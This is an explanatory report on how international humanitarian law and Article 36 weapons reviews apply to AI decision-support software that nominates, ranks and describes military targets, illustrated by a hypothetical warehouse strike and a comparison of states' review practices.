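# Legal Review of AI Decision-Support Systems in Military Targeting

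## The rules on attacks and the software used to plan them

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought. Most of its modern rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. States check their own use of force against these rules at two points. Lawyers review a new weapon before the armed forces field it, and legal advisers assist commanders while their staffs plan attacks. States developed both practices for bombs, guns and human planners. Armed forces now also plan attacks with software that finds, ranks and describes targets, and its makers may retrain or replace it every few weeks.

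In a hypothetical case, at 03:40, software in an air operations centre proposes a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town. It has labelled the warehouse an ammunition store with a confidence of 0.87, based on drone video of lorries, some intercepted phone signals and a satellite image from the previous week. It ranks the warehouse fourth among the night's targets, recommends a particular bomb and estimates two civilian deaths. A language model has added a paragraph justifying the strike. An officer has perhaps ten minutes to review the proposal.

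Lawyers may have examined the software two years ago, before it went into service, but the contractor has since replaced the model that recognises ammunition stores, most recently eleven days ago. A legal adviser may look at the entry within the next ten minutes to check that this strike would be lawful, but will see the 0.87 and the paragraph and little of what produced them.

### What the law requires of an attack

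The rule of distinction comes first, since a strike on a civilian target is unlawful however carefully the attacker carries it out. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

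Whether an object is a military objective can change quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus could be a military objective by use while it carried soldiers, but not afterwards. A tank is a military objective by nature, so its status does not change in this way. The imagined warehouse is like the bus, and its status may have changed in the week since the satellite image was taken.

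Proportionality applies once the target is a military one. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the warehouse does hold ammunition. If the only civilian nearby is a night watchman, the strike is probably proportionate. If forty families are sleeping next door and the warehouse holds only a few crates of rifle rounds, it is not. The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so a strike can be unlawful even if it kills nobody, and may be lawful even if it kills people whose deaths nobody could have foreseen. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Software can estimate that a strike will kill two civilians, but deciding whether two is excessive is a different kind of judgment.

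Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. For the warehouse, precautions might mean keeping a drone overhead for another hour, using a smaller bomb, or waiting until the night shift has gone home.

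How much verification Article 57 requires depends on the word "feasible", which the article does not define. It is usually read to mean what is practicable in the circumstances. A force that can search a week of video in seconds can feasibly verify more than one that cannot. But if the same tool produces targets faster than people can check them, it leaves less time to verify each one.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, pairs the Protocol's rules on attacks with numbered rules of customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The scope of customary law is less settled than a numbered list makes it appear. Turkey, which is also outside the Protocol, told a meeting on autonomous weapons in September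 2026 that by accepting the wording of the text it was not admitting that the text reflected settled custom, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

### Who has to apply the rules

Article 57 places the duties to verify, to choose the less harmful means and to hold back from an excessive attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase covers the staff officers who build the target list as well as the commander who gives final approval. Some states declared when they joined the Protocol that certain of these duties apply only at or above a given level of command, though the text draws no such line. The article does not name who must cancel an attack, but the natural reading is that the duty binds whoever is able to stop it, which may be a pilot.

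The software behind the 03:40 entry did a fair amount of the planning in the everyday sense, but it is not one of "those who plan". According to the ICRC position paper, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. But in a separate submission on military AI, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use these tools and holds that well-designed ones may reduce civilian harm. States took the same starting point in the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which places the law's obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

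Under a rival reading in the legal literature, Article 57 prescribes an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it, so a sufficiently good machine might one day do the job as well as a person. This reading takes the text literally on the content of the duties. It is harder to reconcile with the word "those" in "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that the duties fall on people.

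### What decision-support software does

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or predicts information and makes suggestions, while a person decides. Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describes its output as indicating, predicting or recommending. A system might flag a vehicle in hours of video, forecast where a column of troops is heading, nominate a target, or do several of these. Earlier "expert systems" followed rules that people wrote by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from data, and a lawyer cannot read these the way they can read a rule.

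The warehouse entry involves most of the kinds of targeting software now in use or on offer. Fusion software combined the drone video, phone signals and satellite image into one picture, and if it attached the phones to the wrong building, everything that relies on that picture is wrong too. A detection model trained on labelled images produced the label and the 0.87 score. The score measures how closely the scene matches the pattern the model learned for an ammunition store. It does not measure whether destroying the place would bring a definite advantage tonight, which is the second half of the Article 52 test.

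Other systems score people. Blanchard and Bruun describe how software can mark someone as a potential target because data on their daily movements and habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. The legal question is whether the person is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Resemblance to a suspect is some evidence of this, but it may be weak.

Ranking determines which potential targets anyone looks at, though it seems the most harmless function. Weapon matching pairs a target with a munition, which bears directly on the Article 57 duty to choose means that spare civilians. Language models now help with attack planning too. Blanchard and Bruun cite a US company that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target, trained on material that reportedly included military doctrine and humanitarian law. Text drafted by a language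 model carries a danger of its own, because it can be equally fluent whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

The US military already uses such software in combat. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran had begun. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That figure covers strikes the platform helped with in some way, so it does not show how many targets the software nominated or how long anyone spent on each.

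### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as a shape or a heat signature. An autonomous weapon need not involve AI. Under the ICRC definition, landmines are autonomous weapons, and so are some of the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles.

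The difference matters in law because of what the user knows. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit or when, so they have to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A person reading the 03:40 entry can apply all three rules to one warehouse and one bomb, and a mistake by the software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

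The main dispute about decision-support systems is how much reassurance to take from having a person make the final decision. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that militaries and commentators wrongly treat these tools as benign aids. They find that, in the reported practice of the Israeli forces since October 2023, software helps identify, select and nominate targets so extensively that it may displace people from legally significant decisions. Reported practice is weaker evidence than access to the systems would be, but the concern extends beyond Israel. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI also shortens the time available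 to intervene. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can turn the person who decides into a passive approver.

A system can also move between the two categories when its mode changes. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target automatically. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that a system's category may depend on its configuration and the orders given as much as on the machine. The UN expert group's working description of an autonomous weapon instead depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the UN transcript of its chair's remarks in September 2026. That description would seem to cover a Patriot even when its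 crew operates it manually.

The chair also distinguished between planners determining a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and giving the weapon a category of targets to choose from. A nomination list produced by decision-support software does not fit clearly into either case. When staff take only seconds to approve a target that software picked out, it is unclear in what sense they determined it.

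The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a later United Nations transcript. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement, though the United States and Russia were reluctant to make it binding. An agreement on those terms would concern systems that can engage targets on their own. Software that only makes recommendations would remain under the general rules.

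### Where the software enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle, which starts with a commander's aims and moves through finding and approving targets, attacking them and assessing the results. Doctrines divide this cycle differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines' versions into four phases.

| Phase | What people do | Where software enters |
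|---|---|---|
| Aims | Commanders set the goals of the campaign | Little direct use so far; wargaming tools may shape goals indirectly |
| Target development | Staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack | Nominating and ranking targets, matching weapons, estimating civilian harm, drafting plans |
| Execution | Forces find the target and attack it | Tracking the target, alerting operators to its location, showing which weapons are available |
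| Assessment | Staff judge what the attack achieved | Estimating damage from imagery, supporting after-action reports |

In practice the phases overlap and can return to earlier ones, and the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. The most important legal judgment about the warehouse, that it is an ammunition store, may have been made during target development several days earlier and can look like a settled fact by the time of execution. A lawyer knows to look for an autonomous weapon in the execution phase, the only one in which it operates, but decision-support software is not confined to a single phase.

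Two legal checks apply, a weapons review before fielding and legal advice during operations. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review examines the equipment and its expected uses, not particular attacks. Article 82 requires that commanders have access to legal advice when they need it. The legal adviser assesses a particular attack and largely has to accept the software as it is.

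## How states review new weapons

The duty to review new weapons comes from a single sentence, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to check whether the weapon complies with the Protocol and any other international law that binds that state. The drafters defined none of the key terms and did not specify who should carry out the review or how. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that Article 36 is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

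The article requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so a review can have more than two outcomes. The reviewer can reject a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, or approve one that raises no special problem. Many weapons fall in between, and for these the reviewer can attach conditions of use, such as a ban on firing the weapon in towns.

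The article's four verbs cover every stage of procurement. A state studies a weapon while it is still a concept or a set of drawings, develops it by building and testing prototypes, acquires it by buying it from a company or another government, and adopts it by taking it into service. Adoption may also cover equipment that the forces already own and start to use in a new way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a pamphlet from about 2016, includes novel uses of existing equipment in what may need a review.

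*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's handbook for governments, advises a state that makes its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again during testing, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase contract. This is partly to save money, since a government that waits may spend years paying for a weapon it cannot lawfully use. "New" means new to the state concerned, so a mortar that another army has used for thirty years still needs a review when a country first buys it. A state should also review a weapon it already owns if it joins a treaty that might affect the weapon's legality.

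Governments considered the legality of future weapons long before the 1970s. In 1868 an international commission met in St Petersburg at Russia's invitation and agreed to renounce explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grammes in wars between the participating states. The participants also reserved the right to reach an understanding on later improvements in weaponry, once someone drew up a precise proposal. Lawand traces the idea of legal review to this clause, although under it governments would decide together and none had to examine its own arsenal.

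While negotiating the Protocol, some states again wanted a joint system and proposed a special international mechanism to assess new weapons, according to Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a blog article by Goussac and Liivoja. The proposal won little support, and Article 36 left the task to each state. The experts who prepared the negotiations were already worried about automation, which they thought would steadily reduce the soldier's role on the battlefield.

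### The steps of a review

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a ground-launched rocket that scatters burning fuel, to destroy enemy fuel depots and vehicle parks. The reviewer first decides whether Article 36 applies. It does here, because the rocket is plainly a weapon and the state has never owned one. A tactical radio would probably fall outside the article, and British reviewers would then write a "non-review" recording the decision and the reasons for it. They do review software that processes target data, though how far the duty extends to software is disputed.

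The reviewer then looks for rules about this kind of weapon in the treaties that the state has joined and in customary law. The ICRC guide lists the main ones. Poison, biological and chemical weapons, and lasers designed to blind people are banned outright, so if the rocket carried a nerve agent, the review would end here. The rules on incendiary weapons limit their use but do not ban them. A 1980 treaty forbids attacks with ground-launched incendiary weapons on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, unless the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The customary rules in the ICRC's list require particular care to avoid harming civilians. They also prohibit using incendiary weapons against people if a less harmful weapon could feasibly put them out of action.

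In addition to a restriction of this kind, the rocket must satisfy the general rules that apply to every weapon. One prohibits weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Others prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and weapons that may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

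To answer these questions, the reviewer asks for test results showing how close the rocket lands to its aiming point, how often it fails, and how far the fire spreads. The reviewer also considers medical evidence, including the likely death rate and whether a reasonably equipped field hospital could treat the wounds. Military doctors are familiar with burns, but Lawand recommends closer scrutiny of weapons that injure in ways medical staff have not seen before.

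If tests show that the rocket reliably hits a depot-sized target and that the fire stays within about fifty metres except in dry vegetation and high wind, the rocket is not indiscriminate by nature. Burning a fuel tank also causes no suffering in itself. If no other rule covered the weapon, the reviewer would turn to the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a real test of a weapon's lawfulness, but the reviewer doesn't need to settle that here because specific rules already cover fire.

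The review allows the ministry to acquire the rocket, with conditions. Troops may use it against depots, vehicles and similar objects. They may fire it at people only if no less harmful weapon is feasible, though a cautious government might drop that exception to keep the rule simple. They may fire it at a target among civilians only if the target is clearly separate from them. The conditions might also prohibit firing it near dry woodland in summer. The reviewer could also have asked the manufacturer to change the design. If the ministry had wanted the same fuel mixture in a bomb for its aircraft, the 1980 treaty would have been stricter, with no exception for targets that are separate from the civilians around them.

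The conditions a review sets have no effect until someone writes them into the rules of engagement, operating procedures and soldiers' training. Lawand treats this as part of the reviewer's job. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommends keeping a written record so that nobody later overlooks the restrictions.

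If twelve civilians work the night shift at a fuel depot, the commander, not the reviewer, must decide whether burning it would be proportionate, because that depends on the circumstances that night and on what the depot supplies. The reviewer has to consider only a weapon's "normal or expected use", as the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol puts it, and not every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A rocket is not unlawful to buy just because someone might fire it into a village.

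The questions reviewers ask vary somewhat between states. In Boulanin's account, US reviewers ask whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Sweden, Switzerland and the UK also see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on peacekeeping missions may use the same weapon for police work. Sweden and the UK consider likely changes in the law, to avoid buying a weapon that a treaty may soon ban.

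### Who reviews, and who can overrule them

Few governments have published their procedures. The table compares six, drawing mainly on Boulanin's survey, Lawand's guide and the British pamphlet. Some of these procedures may have changed since those sources appeared.

| State | Who reviews | When | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force | When the ministry funds development, when it commits to buying, and at entry into service | Written legal advice; the pamphlet mentions no appeal |
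| Australia (2005 rules) | The head of the Defence Force Legal Service | As major projects pass through approval | The forces need a legal review before they acquire a weapon |
| Switzerland | The defence ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section | From the drafting of specifications, and again after the choice of model | The final purchase requires a positive finding |
| Germany | A steering group from across the defence ministry, under its legal directorate | As early as possible, in phases for complex projects | A recommendation, with no appeal |
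| Sweden | An independent delegation whose members the government appoints | Early, at the request of the authority that wants the weapon | Advice; that authority can appeal to the government |
| United States | The top lawyer of the service acquiring the weapon | Before formal development, and again before the production contract | The forces need a review first; the Pentagon's General Counsel can re-examine the opinion |

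Sweden and the United States had formal reviews by 1974, before states adopted the Protocol in 1977. The Netherlands set up a standing advisory committee by ministerial directive in 1978. Belgium and Norway also use committees, which advise the head of their armed forces. Switzerland began reviewing new weapons systematically only in 2007.

In Britain, one lawyer follows a new technology from early in its development and drafts the review. The procurement team then checks that the lawyer has understood the equipment, and a second lawyer reviews the reasoning and also signs. When the forces need something urgently for an ongoing war, the lawyers may advise orally and write up the advice afterwards. The British lawyers work in a defence think tank, outside the chains of command of the three services. American reviewers belong to the service that wants the weapon, which seems less suited to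 impartial review, although a working group of Pentagon lawyers helps keep the services' interpretations consistent.

Lawyers need other experts to help answer the factual questions in a review. Belgium's committee includes a military doctor, and Norway's has members from operational planning, logistics and defence research. Sweden's delegation has included weapons researchers and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. In the United States, the Army's top lawyer can require a weapon's developer to carry out experiments, including studies of the wounds the weapon causes. The experts named in these procedures are mostly doctors, engineers and military planners, though Boulanin also mentions software developers in describing the American process.

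Countries differ on whether anyone may override the reviewer. Lawand finds it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding, because the reviewer is deciding whether the state would break its legal obligations. Goussac and Liivoja agree that a finding of unlawfulness should prevail over any advice in favour of using the weapon. They add that decision-makers can still reject a weapon found lawful on technical, strategic or ethical grounds. The Swiss rule comes close to giving the reviewer a veto. German and Swedish reviewers can only advise, and there seems to be no public record of how often either government has gone ahead against their advice. Reviewing a weapon early may matter more than having a formal veto, since a ministry will find it easier to abandon a design than a production order.

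Lawand reads Article 36 as requiring at least a formal procedure, with a standing body to carry out reviews. Buchan would accept a temporary committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. According to Buchan, most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly concluded that the advice of a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can sometimes replace a formal review.

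Article 36 leaves room for this because it requires a determination but does not specify what form it must take. The difficulty is practical. A formal reviewer can order tests and spend months with engineers, while an adviser in the field may lack the technical knowledge and have no one to ask, as Buchan concedes for AI systems in particular. The adviser looking at the 03:40 warehouse entry could judge that strike, but could hardly review the software behind it in ten minutes.

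### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol has 174 parties, so Article 36 binds most states by treaty. Whether the United States, Israel and other non-parties have the same duty depends on customary law. A practice becomes custom only if it is general and states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Buchan describes a problem known as the Baxter paradox. Once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty.

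International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating very widespread and representative participation in a treaty as itself evidence of custom. The argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, and Buchan counts both the 1868 declaration and the Protocol as doing so. The 1868 text adds little support, because its signatories promised to discuss future weapons with one another, not to review their own.

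Buchan sees two larger problems with treating Article 36 as customary law. First, most parties probably do not carry out reviews, so the treaty's wide membership is weak evidence of what states do. Second, the practice of states outside the treaty deserves particular weight, but Buchan knows of only two that carry out reviews, the United States and Israel. Neither accepts that it has to, so their reviews are poor evidence of a customary duty. The US Department of Defense requires reviews as a matter of policy, and the United States has told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews are the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but added that Article 36 does not bind it.

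Another argument for requiring reviews is based on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The United States and Israel are parties to the Conventions, so this argument applies to them whether or not they joined the Protocol. The ICRC considers the review of new weapons part of this duty. Buchan agrees, arguing that a state cannot ensure respect for the law if it sends weapons to its forces without checking whether those forces can use them lawfully.

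Even so, the resulting duty is narrower than Article 36. It requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage. It also covers only humanitarian law, while an Article 36 review must cover every rule of international law that applies to the state.

Lawand argues more simply that a state forbidden to use unlawful weapons must logically check whether its weapons are lawful. This is a good reason to review weapons, but it does not quite establish a duty, because a government that reviewed nothing and happened to field only lawful weapons would not have broken the rules on weapons. The argument from Article 1 is stronger because it concerns a state's effort as well as the result. Non-parties therefore probably owe some check before fielding a weapon, but the case that they owe the full Article 36 process is weak.

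The practical difference is smaller than the legal one for the United States, which has been reviewing weapons for half a century. The practical difference is mainly in scope. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires reviews for the acquisition of "weapons or weapon systems", while Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare. A department can also rewrite its own policy more easily than a state can leave a treaty. The dispute has more effect on non-parties that are not known to review weapons at all, a group that on Buchan's account would include Turkey, an exporter of armed drones.

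### How many states review, and what they disclose

In 2015, Boulanin counted 12 to 15 states known to have a review mechanism. A year later, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, put the number at 15 to 20, according to the ICRC's account of a round table in Sanremo, *Legal review of new weapons*. In 2019, Griffiths gave a figure of fewer than 20 in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. Buchan repeats that figure in 2026, so the most recent one in print is about seven years old.

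The counts are also imprecise. Giacca gave the total as a share of the Protocol's parties but included the United States, which is not a party. Some states may review weapons without disclosing how. As of 2006, France and the UK had told the ICRC that they conducted reviews under ministry instructions but had not made those instructions available. Even if the true number were 40, more than three-quarters of the parties would be neglecting a duty that has bound many of them for decades.

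Boulanin suggests several reasons why some states do not review new weapons. Some governments may not know about the requirement, and others lack the money, lawyers or technical staff. Some have no arms industry and trust that the country selling them weapons has already reviewed them. Giacca likewise said that many states rely on information from manufacturers and on other governments' reviews.

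Article 36 places the duty of review on each state, and Lawand is explicit that a buyer cannot simply accept the view of the seller, the manufacturer or another government. For example, over three-quarters of UN members have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A seller outside the treaty could correctly find a mine lawful for its own army and sell it to a country that is barred from using it. States also interpret the same treaty differently and use the same weapon in different ways. The UK therefore conducts its own review even when an ally has already reviewed the equipment and put it into service.

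A state that buys a weapon can still use evidence from others. Testing is expensive, and a small country that has bought twenty missiles cannot fire ten of them to check the accuracy figures. Boulanin suggests letting the manufacturer run the tests under agreed conditions. The United States similarly sends a military adviser to the factory, and when it exports a system it can share some information from its own review. But governments are often reluctant to share test results, because the results contain secrets and a state may fear liability if a weapon it vouched for fails. The buyer's lawyers may have little more than the seller's brochure and the data the contract requires the seller to provide.

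Secrecy makes it hard to judge the reviews that do take place. Article 84 of the Protocol obliges parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, and Lawand reads this as covering their review procedures. No rule obliges them to publish the findings. British reviews deal with classified material on how weapons perform. Accounts of American practice conflict. Lawand, citing the former Pentagon lawyer Hays Parks, reported in 2006 that most US reviews were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests, but Boulanin wrote in 2015 that the records are classified because they contain secret and commercially sensitive data. Either the US had begun to classify more of its reviews in the meantime, or the two accounts refer to different documents.

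Sweden is relatively open about its reviews. Its delegation reports to the government every year, conducts about two or three reviews annually, and must release unclassified documents to anyone who asks. In most other countries, outsiders cannot find out how many weapons reviewers have rejected, what conditions they attached, or whether troops followed them. When a government answers criticism of a new system by saying that its lawyers have reviewed it, outsiders usually cannot check how thorough the review was. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state can build some confidence by explaining how it reviews weapons, even if it keeps the results secret.

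### Efforts to spread and improve reviews

International meetings have urged states to review weapons for more than twenty-five years. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions, did so in 1999 and 2003, when Canada and Denmark pledged to re-examine their own procedures. In 2001 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons made a similar appeal. In a later report to the wider Red Cross movement, the ICRC described progress as slow.

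Smaller meetings have focused on how to conduct reviews. In 2015 the UK hosted what it called the first international forum on weapons reviews, with fourteen states, and that September SIPRI held a seminar with six. All six governments already conducted reviews of some kind, so the seminar helped experienced reviewers compare practices but did little to bring in new ones.

Australia then began a series of expert meetings on autonomous weapons, the first in Sydney in March 2023. Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) presents articles that grew out of that meeting, including one by Boddens Hosang on the Netherlands' experience of being more transparent about its reviews. Experts from eight states attended the second meeting, in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024, according to the official report quoted in barnoldlaw's law blog post *Weapons* (2024). The third took place in Geneva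 on 10 and 11 March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts spent the first day presenting their national practices, including how they review autonomous and AI-enabled systems. States chose whether to take part and what to reveal.

In 2023, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on general wording about weapons reviews, which Articles of War's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* reproduces. Under this wording, reviews must try to assess whether a system can be used in conformity with international law, and should consider its technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target. The group added that exchanging good practice could help. The wording gives reviewers a minimum set of factors to consider, but each government still decides how much evidence is enough.

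*Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* could offer more detailed guidance. Goussac, Liivoja, Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Wolf have been compiling it from states' submissions to the UN group and from consultations with officials, companies and academics. It was still forthcoming in August 2025, and no final version seems to be public as of December 2026.

The ICRC has taken longer to update its own guide. It was already working on the update in 2016, and its *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) still described a project to reflect current practice and the difficulties of reviewing new technologies. No new edition appears to have come out. A government that sets up a review procedure today therefore still has the 2006 edition to work from. That edition sorts the evidence a reviewer needs under four headings: the weapon's technical description, technical performance,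 health effects and environmental effects.

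## Whether decision-support software has to be reviewed

The four headings of evidence in the ICRC guide are useful only once a government has decided that a product needs a review, and lawyers dispute whether the software behind the 03:40 warehouse entry needs one. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a program that suggests targets to an officer does not itself destroy anything. If none of the three terms covers it, a party to the Protocol may field it without first checking its legality, and the legal adviser with ten minutes to spare may be the first lawyer to consider it.

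### Weapon, weapon system, means and method

Klonowska (2022), a legal researcher writing on the ICRC's blog, says the drafters deliberately left Article 36's key terms undefined so that states could not escape the duty of review by giving new equipment a new name. The working definitions come from governments and scholars.

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Some governments, including Austria and France, count certain cyber operations that disable networks or delete data as attacks, so in their view software can be a weapon. Software that only recommends a strike is not a weapon even under this wider definition, because it does no harm until someone acts on the recommendation.

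A weapon system consists of the weapon and anything that is an "integral element" of it. The Netherlands and Switzerland gave the UN expert group the example of a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system, which reviewers must consider when they review the missile. Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to intercept and steers the interceptor. Because these steps run without interruption, Buchan treats the whole as one weapon system. A US Army regulation of 1979 is much narrower, counting only components that directly injure or damage. Taken literally, it would include Iron Dome's interceptor but not its radar.

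Lawyers once treated "means of warfare" as another word for weapons. The modern definition comes from *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003), by a British army lawyer who reviewed the army's land equipment. This definition covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". McClelland's example is a mine-clearance vehicle, which injures nobody but opens the way for an attack. McClelland was proposing to read "means" and "methods" together, but later writers used the phrase to define means alone.

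Governments define means of warfare differently. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects answers from defence ministries. Germany's definition includes objects that directly influence defensive as well as offensive capabilities, which could cover a missile-warning network. Belgium has no separate category for means and includes them in its definition of a weapon, which is something designed to put people or equipment out of action. The Netherlands reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage. New Zealand may review means, but admits that their limits are hard to define. Norway's rule is the most relevant to decision-support software because it requires an assessment of systems that support operational planning, whatever they are called. Austria's definition for cyber operations, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*,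 covers software used, designed or intended to conduct an attack, so it might not cover a tool that helps someone decide whether to attack.

A method of warfare is the way forces use a weapon or means as a general practice, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. It does not include one commander's choice of tactics on a particular day. In the Netherlands, the legal adviser deployed with the unit deals with such choices, and lawyers check long-term doctrine through a separate process. By 2017 the Dutch review commission had examined only one method.

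### Five kinds of software

McClelland also explained how the definition of means would apply to military communications systems, which by 2003 already did more than pass messages. Software that analyses target data and provides a "target solution or profile" is a means because it forms part of the targeting decision, but software that displays the positions of military units without altering the data, or passes the data on, is not. Buchan relies on a similar test from SIPRI, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting.

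| Software | Integral element of a weapon system? | Direct impact on offensive capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation map | No, unless it guides a munition | No |
| Logistics forecaster | No | Unclear |
| Drone video classifier | Only if built into the weapon | Yes, if targeting staff use its labels |
| Target-ranking tool | Usually not | Yes |
| General language model | No | Depends on what staff ask it to do |

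The navigation map is the easiest case. Buchan places tools that map terrain or help ships and aircraft navigate outside the definition of means, and McClelland's display example supports the same conclusion. The exception is a map stored in a cruise missile, which the missile compares with the ground below to find its way, because that map is part of a weapon, like the Dutch and Swiss sensor.

Logistics software might predict that a brigade will run out of fuel in four days. The software is not part of any weapon, but it is harder to say whether it is a means of warfare, since a brigade without fuel cannot attack and the mine-clearance vehicle shows that support equipment can count. Perhaps the difference is that the vehicle opens the route for an attack, while the forecast affects everything the brigade does, but only the word "direct" in the definition supports that distinction. The SIPRI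 formula is easier to apply, because the forecast is not targeting information. The same program would produce targeting information if analysts ran it on the enemy's fuel supplies to choose which depot to bomb.

The drone video classifier, which labelled the warehouse an ammunition store, is part of a weapon system if it sits in an armed drone and guides the missile. If it sends labels to an analyst at a desk, it is not part of a weapon system, but it is probably a means of warfare. Klonowska gives a very similar example, contrasting a camera feed that only displays information with target-recognition software that interprets it. Where the software runs should not affect whether it is a means of warfare. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that automatic target recognition software is one whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre.

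The target-ranking tool is the clearest example of a means of warfare among the five, since its only purpose is to show staff what to attack first. It usually fails the integral-element test, because the same list can be used for aircraft, artillery and drones, and a person has to act on the list before a weapon is used. If staff connected the list to a launcher, the tool would become part of a weapon system.

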